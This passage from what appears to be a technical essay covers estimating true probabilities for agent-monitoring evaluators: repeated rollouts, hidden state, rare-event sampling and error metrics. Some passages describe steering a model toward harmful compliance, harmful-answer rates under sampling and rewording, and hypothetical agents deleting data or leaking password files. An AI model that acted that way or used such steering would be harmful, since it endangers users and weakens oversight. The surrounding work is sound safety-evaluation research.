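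The most visible drawback is that the memos are repetitive, because each fact is always expressed in the same phrase. An evaluator that handles them well may still do poorly on a real transcript. A language model can write more varied text, but someone then has to check that it has preserved the information. For *QUITE*, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite 1,192 probability statements as natural prose. Their first author then checked every statement against its formal version by hand, which took several months.

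The worlds also have to be small or unusually regular, because each additional three-level factor triples the number of states. Eight such factors have 6,561 combinations, twenty have about 3.5 billion, and forty have about 12 quintillion. Covert transfer avoids this only because its letters are random and independent. If workers chose file names the way people do, favouring certain letters and recognizable words, the other 15 letters might no longer cancel.

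Dai and colleagues report that their three worlds took substantial manual design and verification. They chose all the probabilities and weights themselves, so the 0.86 for the theoretical submission is exact under their rules but isn't an estimate of how real reviewers would judge such a paper.

A designer who needs only a few exact probabilities can avoid much of this work by using symmetry. Sharma and colleagues generate customer-support tickets whose priority follows from a stated rule, so the right answer is normally certain. In one variant, they remove the line that gives the customer's tier, which leaves two priority levels that fit the ticket equally well. If both are equally likely, an evaluator should give neither a probability above 0.5. Jev gave the level it rated most likely an average of 0.89, while the open models that are built on ordinary language models but generate no text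 gave theirs between 0.28 and 0.51.

When the simulated agent is itself a language model, the designer has to run the simulation many times and count how often the event occurs. Symmetry doesn't help in this case, and nobody can write down the probability of every action the agent might take or list all the transcripts it could produce.

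## How can a ground-truth probability be estimated by repeated runs?

When a world has too many states to list, a tester can save the simulation at the moment of the question, run it from there many times with fresh random numbers, and count how often the event occurs. The noise from a limited number of runs is easy to calculate and subtract. Restarting from the right states is harder, because a saved state usually contains facts that the evaluator can't see. Collecting enough runs is also hard when the event is rare.

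### The procedure

1. Stop the simulation when the evaluator gets its question, and save the full state.
2. Restart from that state with a fresh random seed and run to the outcome.
3. Repeat the second step n times and record r, the fraction of runs in which the event occurred.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used repeated runs to find where a coding agent's failed run had gone wrong. They estimated the probability of success after many of the run's steps by restarting the agent from those points. For 47 failed runs of an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, they made 15,576 restarts, about 331 per run.

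To rebuild a state, they started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment) and reran the agent's recorded commands. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps, and dropped the run at the first mismatch. Of 94 runs, 70 passed. The agent then received its recorded messages, a new seed and the remainder of its 100-step budget.

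Shen and colleagues began with eight restarts at each of a series of checkpoints, which gives only a rough estimate of each probability. By their interval method, four successes in eight restarts are compatible with any probability from 0.22 to 0.78, and sixteen in 32 with any from 0.34 to 0.66. If two checkpoints both have a true probability of 0.5, their estimates from eight restarts will typically differ by about 0.25 by chance, so a tester who looks for the largest drop will tend to pick one that chance has exaggerated. In 34 of the 47 runs, the drop that first looked largest shrank after more restarts, and another became the largest.

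They then used the estimates to check language models that had read the transcripts and named the agent's first mistake. At 64 of the 95 steps that the models named, the estimated probability of success didn't fall. The true probability may have fallen slightly at some of these steps. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, the estimates would miss a real drop from 0.55 to 0.45 more than a quarter of the time.

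### The noise from counting

Suppose for now that each rollout succeeds with the ground-truth probability p, which isn't always the case. The observed frequency r then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so its expected squared distance from a report q is

E[(q − r)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

When n = 1, r is the realized outcome and this is the familiar split of the Brier score, so scoring against outcomes is the same test with a single rollout. For hand-off transcripts with the warning sign, where p = 0.54, the noise term is 0.248 with one rollout, 0.025 with ten and 0.0025 with a hundred. By comparison, the constant evaluator's own squared error on these transcripts is 0.0441.

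A tester with at least two rollouts can remove the noise term on average, by using

(q − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

This works because the expected value of r(1 − r) is p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n, so the second term averages exactly p(1 − p)/n. For example, if the evaluator reports 0.75 and six of ten rollouts succeed, the result is 0.0225 − 0.0267 = −0.0042. The tester should keep negative estimates, even though a true squared error can't be negative, because replacing them with zero would make the average over many cases too high.

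The correction is easier to understand with pairs of rollouts. For two outcomes y₁ and y₂ from the same state, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages (q − p)², because each factor averages q − p and the rollouts are independent. The table shows this for a report of q = 0.75 when p = 0.54.

| Two rollouts | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.2916 | 0.0625 |
| One succeeds | 0.4968 | −0.1875 |
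| Both fail | 0.2116 | 0.5625 |

The weighted average is 0.0441, which is 0.21². With more than two rollouts, the average product over all pairs equals the corrected value from the formula above.

Write d for the evaluator's error, q − p, and v for p(1 − p). The variance of the corrected value for one state is

4d²v/n + 2v²/(n(n − 1)).

The first term is zero if the evaluator is perfect. The second comes from chance alone and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n². In the example, the standard deviation is 0.29 with two rollouts, 0.076 with ten and 0.021 with a hundred. Since the true value is 0.0441, ten rollouts give little information about a single case, and a tester has to average over many cases.

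### Many states or many reruns

A tester who can afford B rollouts in total may use them on many states with a few rollouts each, or the reverse. With n rollouts per state, the variance of the average corrected error is

[n × Var(d²) + 4E(d²v) + 2E(v²)/(n − 1)] / B,

where Var(d²) measures how much the evaluator's squared error differs between states. The first term grows with n because more reruns leave fewer states. The last term shrinks with n. The best compromise is

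n = 1 + √(2E(v²)/Var(d²)),

which is about 16 for the constant evaluator in the hand-off world. With 1,000 rollouts, the choices compare as follows. The true value is 0.0147.

| States | Rollouts per state | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.0088 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.0055 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0047 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0065 |

About ten to thirty rollouts per state work nearly as well here as the best number. If an evaluator's errors are similar in every state, Var(d²) is small and more rollouts per state are better.

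Ranking two evaluators requires no noise correction, because the noise term is the same for both and cancels. The most efficient use of rollouts is then to run one from each of many states. Telling the constant evaluator from the perfect one took 490 states with one rollout each. With 20 rollouts per state, it takes about 34 states but nearly 690 rollouts.

Reruns therefore reduce the number of states needed, not the total number of rollouts. That can still be worthwhile, because the agent has to reach each new state and each evaluator has to read another transcript. If a new state takes as many resources as ten rollouts, the best number of rollouts per state for this comparison is about 21.

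Many states are also uninformative. When Shen and colleagues ran each of 150 coding tasks eight times, 77 succeeded every time and 28 never did. A tester could make a few trial runs in every state and use the remaining runs where outcomes vary. Leaving the trial runs out of the final estimates is safest, because choosing states by their early results can bias the frequencies.

### Hidden facts in the saved state

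Reruns from one saved state estimate the full-state probability, not the ground-truth probability. If a tester restarts a hand-off run 1,000 times from a point after an unreliable agent has produced the warning sign, about 400 of the reruns will succeed, because every rerun has the same unreliable agent. The standard error is only 0.015, so an evaluator that correctly reports 0.54 will seem clearly wrong.

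More rollouts only make the tester more confident in the wrong standard, and the noise correction doesn't help because it removes only the luck that varies between rollouts. Shen and colleagues' estimates are also of this kind. Their saved states include files that the agent never opened, and they score every rollout with the same hidden tests. This suits their purpose of finding where a particular run went wrong, but it would be too strict for an evaluator that has only the transcript.

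To fix this, the tester redraws the hidden facts for each rollout, in proportion to how well they fit the evidence. In the hand-off world, before each restart, the tester makes the agent reliable with probability 0.28 and unreliable otherwise. The success rate then approaches 0.54.

The simplest way to draw hidden facts correctly is *rejection sampling*, which means running the simulation repeatedly from the beginning and discarding every run whose visible evidence differs from that in the case. In the hand-off world, this keeps the quarter of runs that show the sign. The method requires no knowledge of probability theory, but it fails for long transcripts because a new run almost never reproduces one word for word. Even if the agent's model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 0.9, the chance of reproducing a 1,000-token transcript would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

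The tester can keep the transcript fixed and calculate how likely each hidden state was to produce it, instead of waiting for a match. For the warning sign, these likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.6, and Bayes' rule turns them into the weights of 0.28 and 0.72 used above. The same method works for a language-model agent given, say, one of five secret instructions. The tester feeds the recorded transcript to the model under each instruction, multiplies the probabilities of the agent's tokens, and weights the rollouts accordingly. This requires access to the model's token probabilities.

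With thousands of possible hidden states, the tester can only try a sample of them, and long transcripts are again a problem. If one state makes every token 1% more likely than another state does, it will have about 21,000 times as much weight after 1,000 tokens. One or two sampled states then dominate the average, even if none of the sampled states fits the transcript well. *Particle filters* reduce this problem by processing the transcript in stages. At each stage, they copy the states that have fit well so far and drop those that haven't.

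A designer can avoid the difficulty by showing the evaluator a short summary that many runs share. A tester who only wants to rank evaluators by squared error doesn't need to resample, because probabilities conditioned on the simulation's full state give the same ranking on average.

Repeated runs can't supply a ground-truth probability when the evaluator is judging a finished run, the task that King and colleagues study, because rerunning the tests on the same files will normally give the same result each time. The evaluator is uncertain only about facts it can't see. The tester would have to vary those facts, for instance by finding other runs with equivalent evidence, or else score the evaluator's estimates against actual outcomes.

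### Reruns of a language-model agent

A language-model agent's chance of success depends on settings that are easy to overlook, such as *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so all reruns are nearly identical and the estimate will be close to 0 or 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them at temperature zero, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. A tester should therefore rerun the agent at the temperature it will have in use.

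The model must also stay the same. A company that offers a model over the internet may update it without changing the model's name, and later reruns would then estimate the success rate of a different agent. Shen and colleagues used models with downloadable weights and fixed every setting in advance. They also checked whether restarts from the first step succeeded as often as the original runs, which can reveal changes in the model or mistakes in the restart procedure.

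If the agent has changed files or started programs, the state of its environment must be saved along with the conversation. *Belayer* (2026), a system that lets agent training recover from crashes, saves the model's context together with the state of its container. It never saves while an action is running, and it always restores into a fresh container. Changes outside the container have to be handled separately. If the first rollout sends an email or deletes a row from a shared database, the second starts from a different state. Shen and colleagues gave their agents no network access, which prevents this but also rules out many realistic tasks.

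Shared caches can make rollouts less independent. If a cache returns the same stored reply to the same prompt, all 100 rollouts may be identical. Partial sharing can still leave outcomes correlated. If the correlation between the outcomes of any two rollouts from a state is 0.1, 100 rollouts estimate the probability only about as precisely as nine independent ones. The corrected squared error is then too high by 0.1 × p(1 − p), or 0.025 for transcripts with the warning sign, no matter how many rollouts the tester adds.

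Reusing a cached test result is safe if the test always gives the same verdict. Shen and colleagues tested identical patches only once and reused the result. They repeated 46 of these tests and found no disagreements. The unedited control branches in *CivWorldBench* offer a similar check on restarting a game simulator.

### Scoring against a single continuation

*ForecastBench-Sim*, released in June 2026, has nearly everything needed for repeated runs. Its worlds are saved Freeciv games with rule-based opponents, so continuing a game requires no calls to a language model. But it scores each forecast against one continuation. As future work, the paper describes running the same world many times with different seeds and scoring forecasts against the resulting frequency.

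The benchmark includes 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 worlds, for example whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. It also includes 2,310 questions about quantities, for which the forecaster gives five percentiles. The questions concern seven dates, from 30 to 210 turns after the report. Separate questions about facts already in the report test whether models can read it, and all nine models examined in detail did well on these.

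On the yes-or-no forecasts, the nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The average over the nine models was 0.205 for the nearest date, 0.287 for the fifth and 0.264 for the last, so at longer range the models did worse than if they had always answered 0.5.

These scores show that some models make large avoidable errors, but not how large those errors are. GPT-5.1's 0.220 could be close to the best possible score or far above it. The number of questions also overstates the amount of evidence, since each world contributes over 400 yes-or-no questions about a single history. If a war destroys a civilization, it determines the answers to dozens of questions, and every model that gave the war a low probability scores badly on all of them. Averaging over 20 continuations per world would reduce the variance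 in each question's outcome by a factor of 20 and show how often the war doesn't happen.

Such frequencies would still be full-state probabilities, because the saved game contains every unit and building. The forecaster sees only a report of about 300 lines and some maps. To estimate the ground-truth probability, the designers would have to generate other games that fit the same report. Comparing forecasts with the full-state frequencies instead would overstate the forecasters' errors.

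Other results depend less on the exact probabilities. Across 30 models, Brier scores on *ForecastBench-Sim* had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on real-world forecasting questions, and 0.63 for the nearest date alone. At the longest range, treasuries fell below the model's tenth percentile about half the time, rather than the expected tenth. The designers also edited saved games, by changing a civilization's government or adding 500 gold, and continued each edited game. When told about the edit, all nine models forecast the edited world better, on average, than their original forecasts did. Ten people also answered 24 of the questions about quantities, and their averaged forecasts did about as well as spreading probability evenly over the possible ranges.

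### One outcome for every step

Hathidara trains an agent to estimate its chance of success at each step, but labels each step with the single outcome of the whole attempt. If an attempt fails after 40 steps, all 40 are labeled 0. These labels are good enough for training because the Brier reward is proper, but they make it harder to find out what the agent has learned.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, training with four versions of the reward reduced the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, and the expected calibration error from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement comes from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 0.057 would have a Brier score of 0.054 and almost no calibration error.

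The first three steps of each attempt give a better test, since 20% of them belong to successful attempts and long failures don't dominate. Always reporting the base rate would score 0.161 on these steps, while the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157. The agents also became better at ranking steps. The probability that a step from a successful attempt got a higher estimate than one from a failed attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

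This gain came mainly from recognizing which *tasks* the agent would fail. On ALFWorld, Hathidara found no clear improvement in telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. The agent may overlook signs that an attempt is going badly, or there may be no such signs yet because both attempts still have the same chance of success. Single outcomes can't distinguish these explanations, but reruns could. Suppose a tester restarted both attempts from the third step, 100 times each. If each succeeded about half the time, there would be no difference for the agent to detect. If one succeeded 80 times and the other 20, the agent would be missing a real difference in their chances of success.

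Running agents repeatedly is expensive, but a tester has to do the runs only once and can then use the same frequencies to test any number of evaluators. King and colleagues rule out evaluators that need repeated runs because of the expense, which is a good reason not to rerun an agent every time a user wants an estimate.

### Rare events

The number of runs needed is a more serious problem for rare events. With n direct runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true probability p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). For p = 0.001, a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs, of which only about 100 contain the event. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports one direct count of eight failures in 100,000 runs. The 95% interval for that count extends from about 3.5 to 16 failures per 100,000, so the upper end is more than four times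 the lower end. Seeing no failures in 3,000 runs shows only that the probability is probably below 0.001.

In *importance sampling*, the tester runs an altered model that produces the event more often, then weights the runs to correct for the change. If the original model would generate run x with probability P(x) and the altered one with probability A(x), the run counts as P(x)/A(x) instead of 1 if it contains the event, and as 0 if it doesn't. The average of these weights over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability under the original model.

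Suppose an agent deletes important data with probability 0.001, and an altered version does so half the time. If the alteration makes every run with a deletion 500 times as likely, each such run gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. A hundred runs of the altered version then contain about 50 deletions, and the estimate has a relative error of roughly 10%, about the same as 100,000 runs of the original agent would give.

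The estimate can mislead if the alteration makes only some ways of failing more likely. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability 0.0005. The altered model fails in the first way half the time, but in the second way a hundred times less often than the original. A test of 100 runs will almost always miss the second way and give an estimate of about 0.0005, half the true value, with no sign of the error. About one test in 2,000 will include the second way, and that single run, with a weight of 100, will push the estimate above 1. The method is still unbiased, but only because these rare, impossibly high estimates offset the low ones on average.

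Angell and colleagues make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests by adding a vector to its internal activations. To keep the importance weights stable, they can mix the altered model with the original or use it only for the first part of the answer. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. They compared most of these estimates with direct counts from 10,000 samples. An event with a probability of 0.0001 would occur only about once in that many samples, so the evidence is better for more common events. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on a judge model to recognize harm.

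They tested only single answers. For conversations with several turns, they give a formula that multiplies the importance weights from each turn, but such products become unstable over long runs. A difference of 1% per token compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, as it also does when a tester weights hidden states. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this a central difficulty for language models. They change the model's parameters through gradual training and penalize changes that make the importance weights too uneven.

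Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events with reliable reference probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. When estimating the probability that certain tokens would appear, which was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. That accuracy is impressive for events that direct sampling would almost never find, but it is too rough to judge whether a guardrail's estimate of 0.001 should have been 0.002. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

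*Splitting* estimates the probability of each stage of an event separately, without changing the model. Suppose the agent opens a file of passwords with probability 0.02 and, once it has opened the file, sends it to a stranger with probability 0.05, so the harmful event has probability p = 0.001. The tester makes 8,000 runs up to the first stage, saves the roughly 160 states in which the agent has opened the file, and makes a total of 5,000 restarts from those states. Multiplying the two observed frequencies gives an estimate of p with a relative error of about 10%, using 13,000 partial runs instead of 100,000 complete ones. This assumes that the agent has the same 0.05 chance of sending the file from every saved state. If the chances vary, 160 states may be too few.

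*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of splitting for text. The method pauses many unfinished answers at regular intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It then copies answers in promising groups and drops some in the others, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total stays the same. The choice of groups affects the estimate's precision but does not bias it.

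For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while random groups were less than one-fifth as efficient as direct sampling. Even with the best grouping and 14,336 samples, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. Liu, Didier and colleagues also ran a version of Angell and colleagues' method for comparison, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

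Splitting has a practical advantage for agents because it needs only the ability to save and restart a run, not the probability of every token. Its results can also be reused if the definition of the event changes. When the researchers later widened their definition of toxicity, splitting's estimates of the new probability were off by 1% to 14%, while the two importance-sampling methods underestimated it by about 60% because they had concentrated on the old definition.

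All of these estimates hold the prompt fixed. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt and remove all randomness from the answer. They estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers as a product of larger probabilities, each for passing a higher threshold after passing the previous one. The method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it can use as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution of token sequences, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often users would see such answers.

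The choice of prompts can matter more than any sampling error. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and the estimate for one of those versions was 0.19.

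## How should the gap between estimate and truth be measured?

A tester who knows the true probability p can compute the error q − p of each reported probability q, but then has to summarize hundreds of errors. Mean squared error is a good default, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator is biased or merely inconsistent, or whether its errors would change anyone's decision. The tester has to ask about the same case several times to distinguish bias from inconsistency, and has to specify the decision that depends on the answer to tell whether the errors would change it.

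### What each metric misses

Four metrics cover most needs:

- *Mean squared error* is the average of (q − p)².
- *KL divergence*, the expected extra log loss, is the average of p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).
- *Signed bias* is the average of q − p, over all cases or within a region, such as cases where p is below 0.5.
- *Rank correlation* measures whether the evaluator puts the cases in the right order. It is 1 if the order is perfect.

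The table applies them to four invented evaluators that judge five cases with true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Evaluator | Reports | Mean squared error | KL divergence | Signed bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every probability | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.083 | 0.189 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Too extreme | 0.02, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85, 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0 | 1 |
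| Right, except for one 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.002 | infinite | −0.02 | 1 |
| Swaps neighbours | 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.032 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.8 |

Rank correlation misses any error that leaves the order intact, so it can't detect a guardrail that estimates every risk at half its true value. It can also be low for a good evaluator. If all the true probabilities lie between 0.50 and 0.55, errors of 0.03 will scramble the order without doing much harm.

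The too-extreme evaluator has an overall signed bias of zero because its errors cancel. Within each region they don't cancel, and its reports are on average 0.115 too low for the two cases below 0.5 and 0.115 too high for the two above. Signed bias is the only one of the four measures that shows the direction of the errors, which a tester needs to know to correct them. But even within a region, signed bias can miss large errors, as it does for the evaluator that swaps neighbours.

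Mean squared error doesn't have these blind spots, but it treats an error of 0.05 the same everywhere. A report of 0.45 for a true probability of 0.50 adds as much to the mean squared error as a report of 0.01 for a true probability of 0.06, although the second understates the risk by a factor of six. KL divergence is more useful for rare harms because it is about twelve times as large in the second case (0.059 versus 0.005).

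KL divergences are hard to interpret on their own, but they limit how large the errors can be. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean squared error is at most half the KL divergence. Jev's divergence of 0.203 in peer review, with 50 examples, therefore means its root-mean-square error was at most 0.32.

### Reports of 0 and 1

If an evaluator reports 0 for an event that can happen, or 1 for an event that might not happen, the KL divergence is infinite. A single such report makes the average infinite. An infinite penalty is defensible in theory, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who really gave an event probability 0. In practice, though, a language model's answer of "0" may only stand for a very small probability.

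Dai and colleagues therefore raised every report below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered every report above 0.999 to 0.999 before computing the divergence. In their comparison of 16 models, this affected 1,149 of 42,300 reports. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 731 of them, more than a quarter of all its reports. Not all of these were mistakes, because the true probability in the covert-transfer world is sometimes exactly 0.

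The penalty for a false certainty depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.001, the third evaluator in the table has a KL divergence of 0.073, slightly worse than the too-extreme evaluator's 0.063. With a cutoff of 0.01, its divergence falls to 0.029 and it ranks first. A tester should therefore choose the cutoff before seeing the results, report how many answers it affected, and check whether another cutoff changes the ranking.

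The order of p and q in the formula matters too. Liu and colleagues swapped them and averaged q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This version adds only 0.062 for a report of 0 when the true probability is 0.06, so false certainty can go almost unpenalized. It is infinite when the true probability is 0 or 1 and the report is anything else, which would make it useless for covert transfer. The version that Dai and colleagues used is also easier to interpret, because it is the log loss that the evaluator could have avoided by reporting the true probability.

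### Separating bias from noise

A language model may give different answers when it gets the same question twice. Let m be its average report for a case over many repetitions, and σ² the variance of the reports. The expected squared error of a single report is

E[(q − p)²] = (m − p)² + σ².

The first term is the squared bias for that case and the second is the noise. To estimate them, the tester asks K times, each time in a new conversation so that the evaluator can't see its earlier answers, and computes the average report q̄ and the sample variance s² (the sum of squared deviations from q̄, divided by K − 1). Then

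- noise ≈ s²
- squared bias ≈ (q̄ − p)² − s²/K

The subtraction is necessary because an average of K reports still contains some noise.

Suppose an evaluator reads the same hand-off transcript, one with the warning sign, five times and reports 0.50, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72. The average is 0.64, which is 0.10 above the true 0.54, and the sample variance s² is 0.0076. The estimated squared bias is 0.10² − s²/5 = 0.0100 − 0.0015 = 0.0085. A single report from this evaluator has an expected squared error of about 0.0161, almost half of which is noise. Averaging five reports would reduce the expected squared error to about 0.0100, but no number of repetitions would bring it below 0.0085.

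As with rollouts, the tester should average these estimates over many cases and keep any negative values. Two reports per case are enough. If p is estimated from repeated runs of the simulation, the tester also has to subtract the noise in that estimate.

A temperature of zero removes most of the noise, but it doesn't make the reports more accurate. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a lower temperature can turn noise into fixed differences between questions, which repetition can't average out. The evaluator above might then report 0.72 every time, and the formula would count its whole error as bias. The evaluator, like the agent, should therefore run at its usual temperature.

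Rewording the question or reordering the evidence usually adds further variation to the evaluator's estimates. A tester can measure this variation by writing several wordings and asking each one several times. If the average estimate depends strongly on the wording, asking the question ten times in the same words will make the evaluator seem more reliable than it is.

### Grouping by truth or by report

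Noise also makes signed bias depend on how the tester groups the cases. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 or 0.7, equally often, and each report is the truth plus or minus 0.2, also equally often. The four equally likely combinations are

| True probability | Report |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 |

The reports are unbiased when grouped by the true probability, averaging 0.3 when the truth is 0.3 and 0.7 when it is 0.7. But the same evaluator looks overconfident when the cases are grouped by the probability it reported, because the truth is 0.7 whenever it reports 0.9 and 0.3 whenever it reports 0.1. An extreme report is more likely than a moderate one to contain an error in the extreme direction, even if the evaluator has no tendency to exaggerate.

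Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this effect to explain a contradiction in psychology. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions grouped judgments by objective probability and generally found people too cautious, while those studying calibration grouped judgments by stated probability and generally found people overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got either result from the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both effects in a model where people report a true judgment plus random error. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), published in the same journal, criticised their account. Noise and real overconfidence can occur together, and a tester who can question an evaluator repeatedly can measure how much of each there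 is.

The overconfidence in the example is real for someone who has only the evaluator's report. When the report is 0.9, that person should expect 0.7. They could correct for this by reading 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.1 as 0.3.

| | Original reports | Corrected reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average truth at the highest report | 0.7 (report 0.9) | 0.7 (report 0.7) |
| Average report when the truth is 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
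| Average report when the truth is 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The corrected reports are perfectly calibrated, but they now look too cautious when grouped by the true probability. The constant evaluator in the hand-off world is also calibrated, yet its reports are too high when the true probability is 0.54 and too low when it is 0.82. Any evaluator that misses some of the evidence and compensates by staying near the average will give reports that are too low for the most dangerous actions, so a tester who finds this pattern hasn't necessarily found a tendency to play down danger.

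It is worth grouping cases both by the evaluator's report and by the true probability, though the second is possible only when the true probabilities are known. Grouping by report shows how to interpret the evaluator's numbers, and grouping by truth shows which cases it gets wrong. Repeated reports of the same case then help the tester choose a remedy. In the example, the errors are all noise, so averaging many reports of each case would reduce the mean squared error toward zero, while the correction only halves it. Averaging would not reduce the error if the evaluator gave the same wrong answer every time.

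### Errors that change decisions

Suppose a human would complete the hand-off task with probability 0.6. The person in charge should leave the task with the agent if the agent's probability of success is above 0.6 and intervene if it is below. With the warning sign, the agent's true probability is 0.54, so they should intervene. A report of 0.46 would lead them to do so. A report of 0.62 has an error of the same size, but it would lead them to leave the task with the agent, which lowers the probability of success from 0.60 to 0.54. This loss of 0.06 is the *regret* of the decision, the difference between the best available expected result and the one obtained. A report of 0.10 has a much larger error but would cause no regret at this threshold.

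In general, an error matters only if the threshold t lies between the report and the truth, and the regret is then |t − p|. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average regret for a report above the truth is

∫ₚ^q (t − p) dt = (q − p)²/2,

and the result is the same for a report below it. Mean squared error is therefore twice the average regret of someone whose threshold could be anything. Ferrer and Ramos describe a general version of this result, in which the expected value of a proper score is an integral over many decision problems. KL divergence corresponds to a different mix of thresholds, with weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)). A threshold of 0.01 then counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5.

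If the tester knows the decision threshold, regret at that threshold is the most relevant metric. But it can hide large errors that would matter if the threshold changed, so the tester should also report a metric that covers other thresholds.

### Beliefs and decisions in language models

Some evaluators also make the decision themselves, and may not act on the probability they report. Sun, Wang and colleagues at Northwestern University tested the estimate and the decision separately in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave each model a table of past cases that recorded a yes-or-no outcome and either zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features, then asked about a new case. The probability of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present, and rose by a fixed amount with each one. For each possible number of features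 present, the table had 50 rows, and the share with a positive outcome exactly matched the true probability.

They chose 49 target probabilities, from 0.02 to 0.98, and presented the table for each in five random orders. In one conversation, the model reported a probability and was told it would be scored by squared error. In others, it chose a label for the new case under one of nine loss functions. The penalties for a false positive and a false negative always added up to 10, and their split set the threshold for choosing the positive label at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

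Sun and colleagues split the total regret into two parts. *Belief loss* is the regret the model would have had if it had acted on its reported probability. The *optimization residual* is the rest, and it is negative if the model acted better than its report implied. They divided each regret by the largest possible loss from a wrong choice under that loss function. For example, if the true probability is 0.54 and the threshold is 0.6, a wrong positive label has a loss of 6 and a wrong negative one has a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.46 × 6 = 2.76 for the positive label and 0.54 × 4 = 2.16 for the negative one, so choosing the positive label gives a regret of 0.60, or 0.10 after dividing by 6.

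| Report | Label chosen | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.46 | Positive | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.62 | Positive | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.62 | Negative | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and several Gemini and Claude models at high effort had no regret. The next table shows regret for three and five features, as a percentage of the largest possible regret. The last column measures regret against a different standard, explained below.

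| Model and reasoning effort | Total, three features | Total, five features | Belief loss, five | Residual, five | Total against exact matches, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, high | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
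| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 4.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, minimal | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
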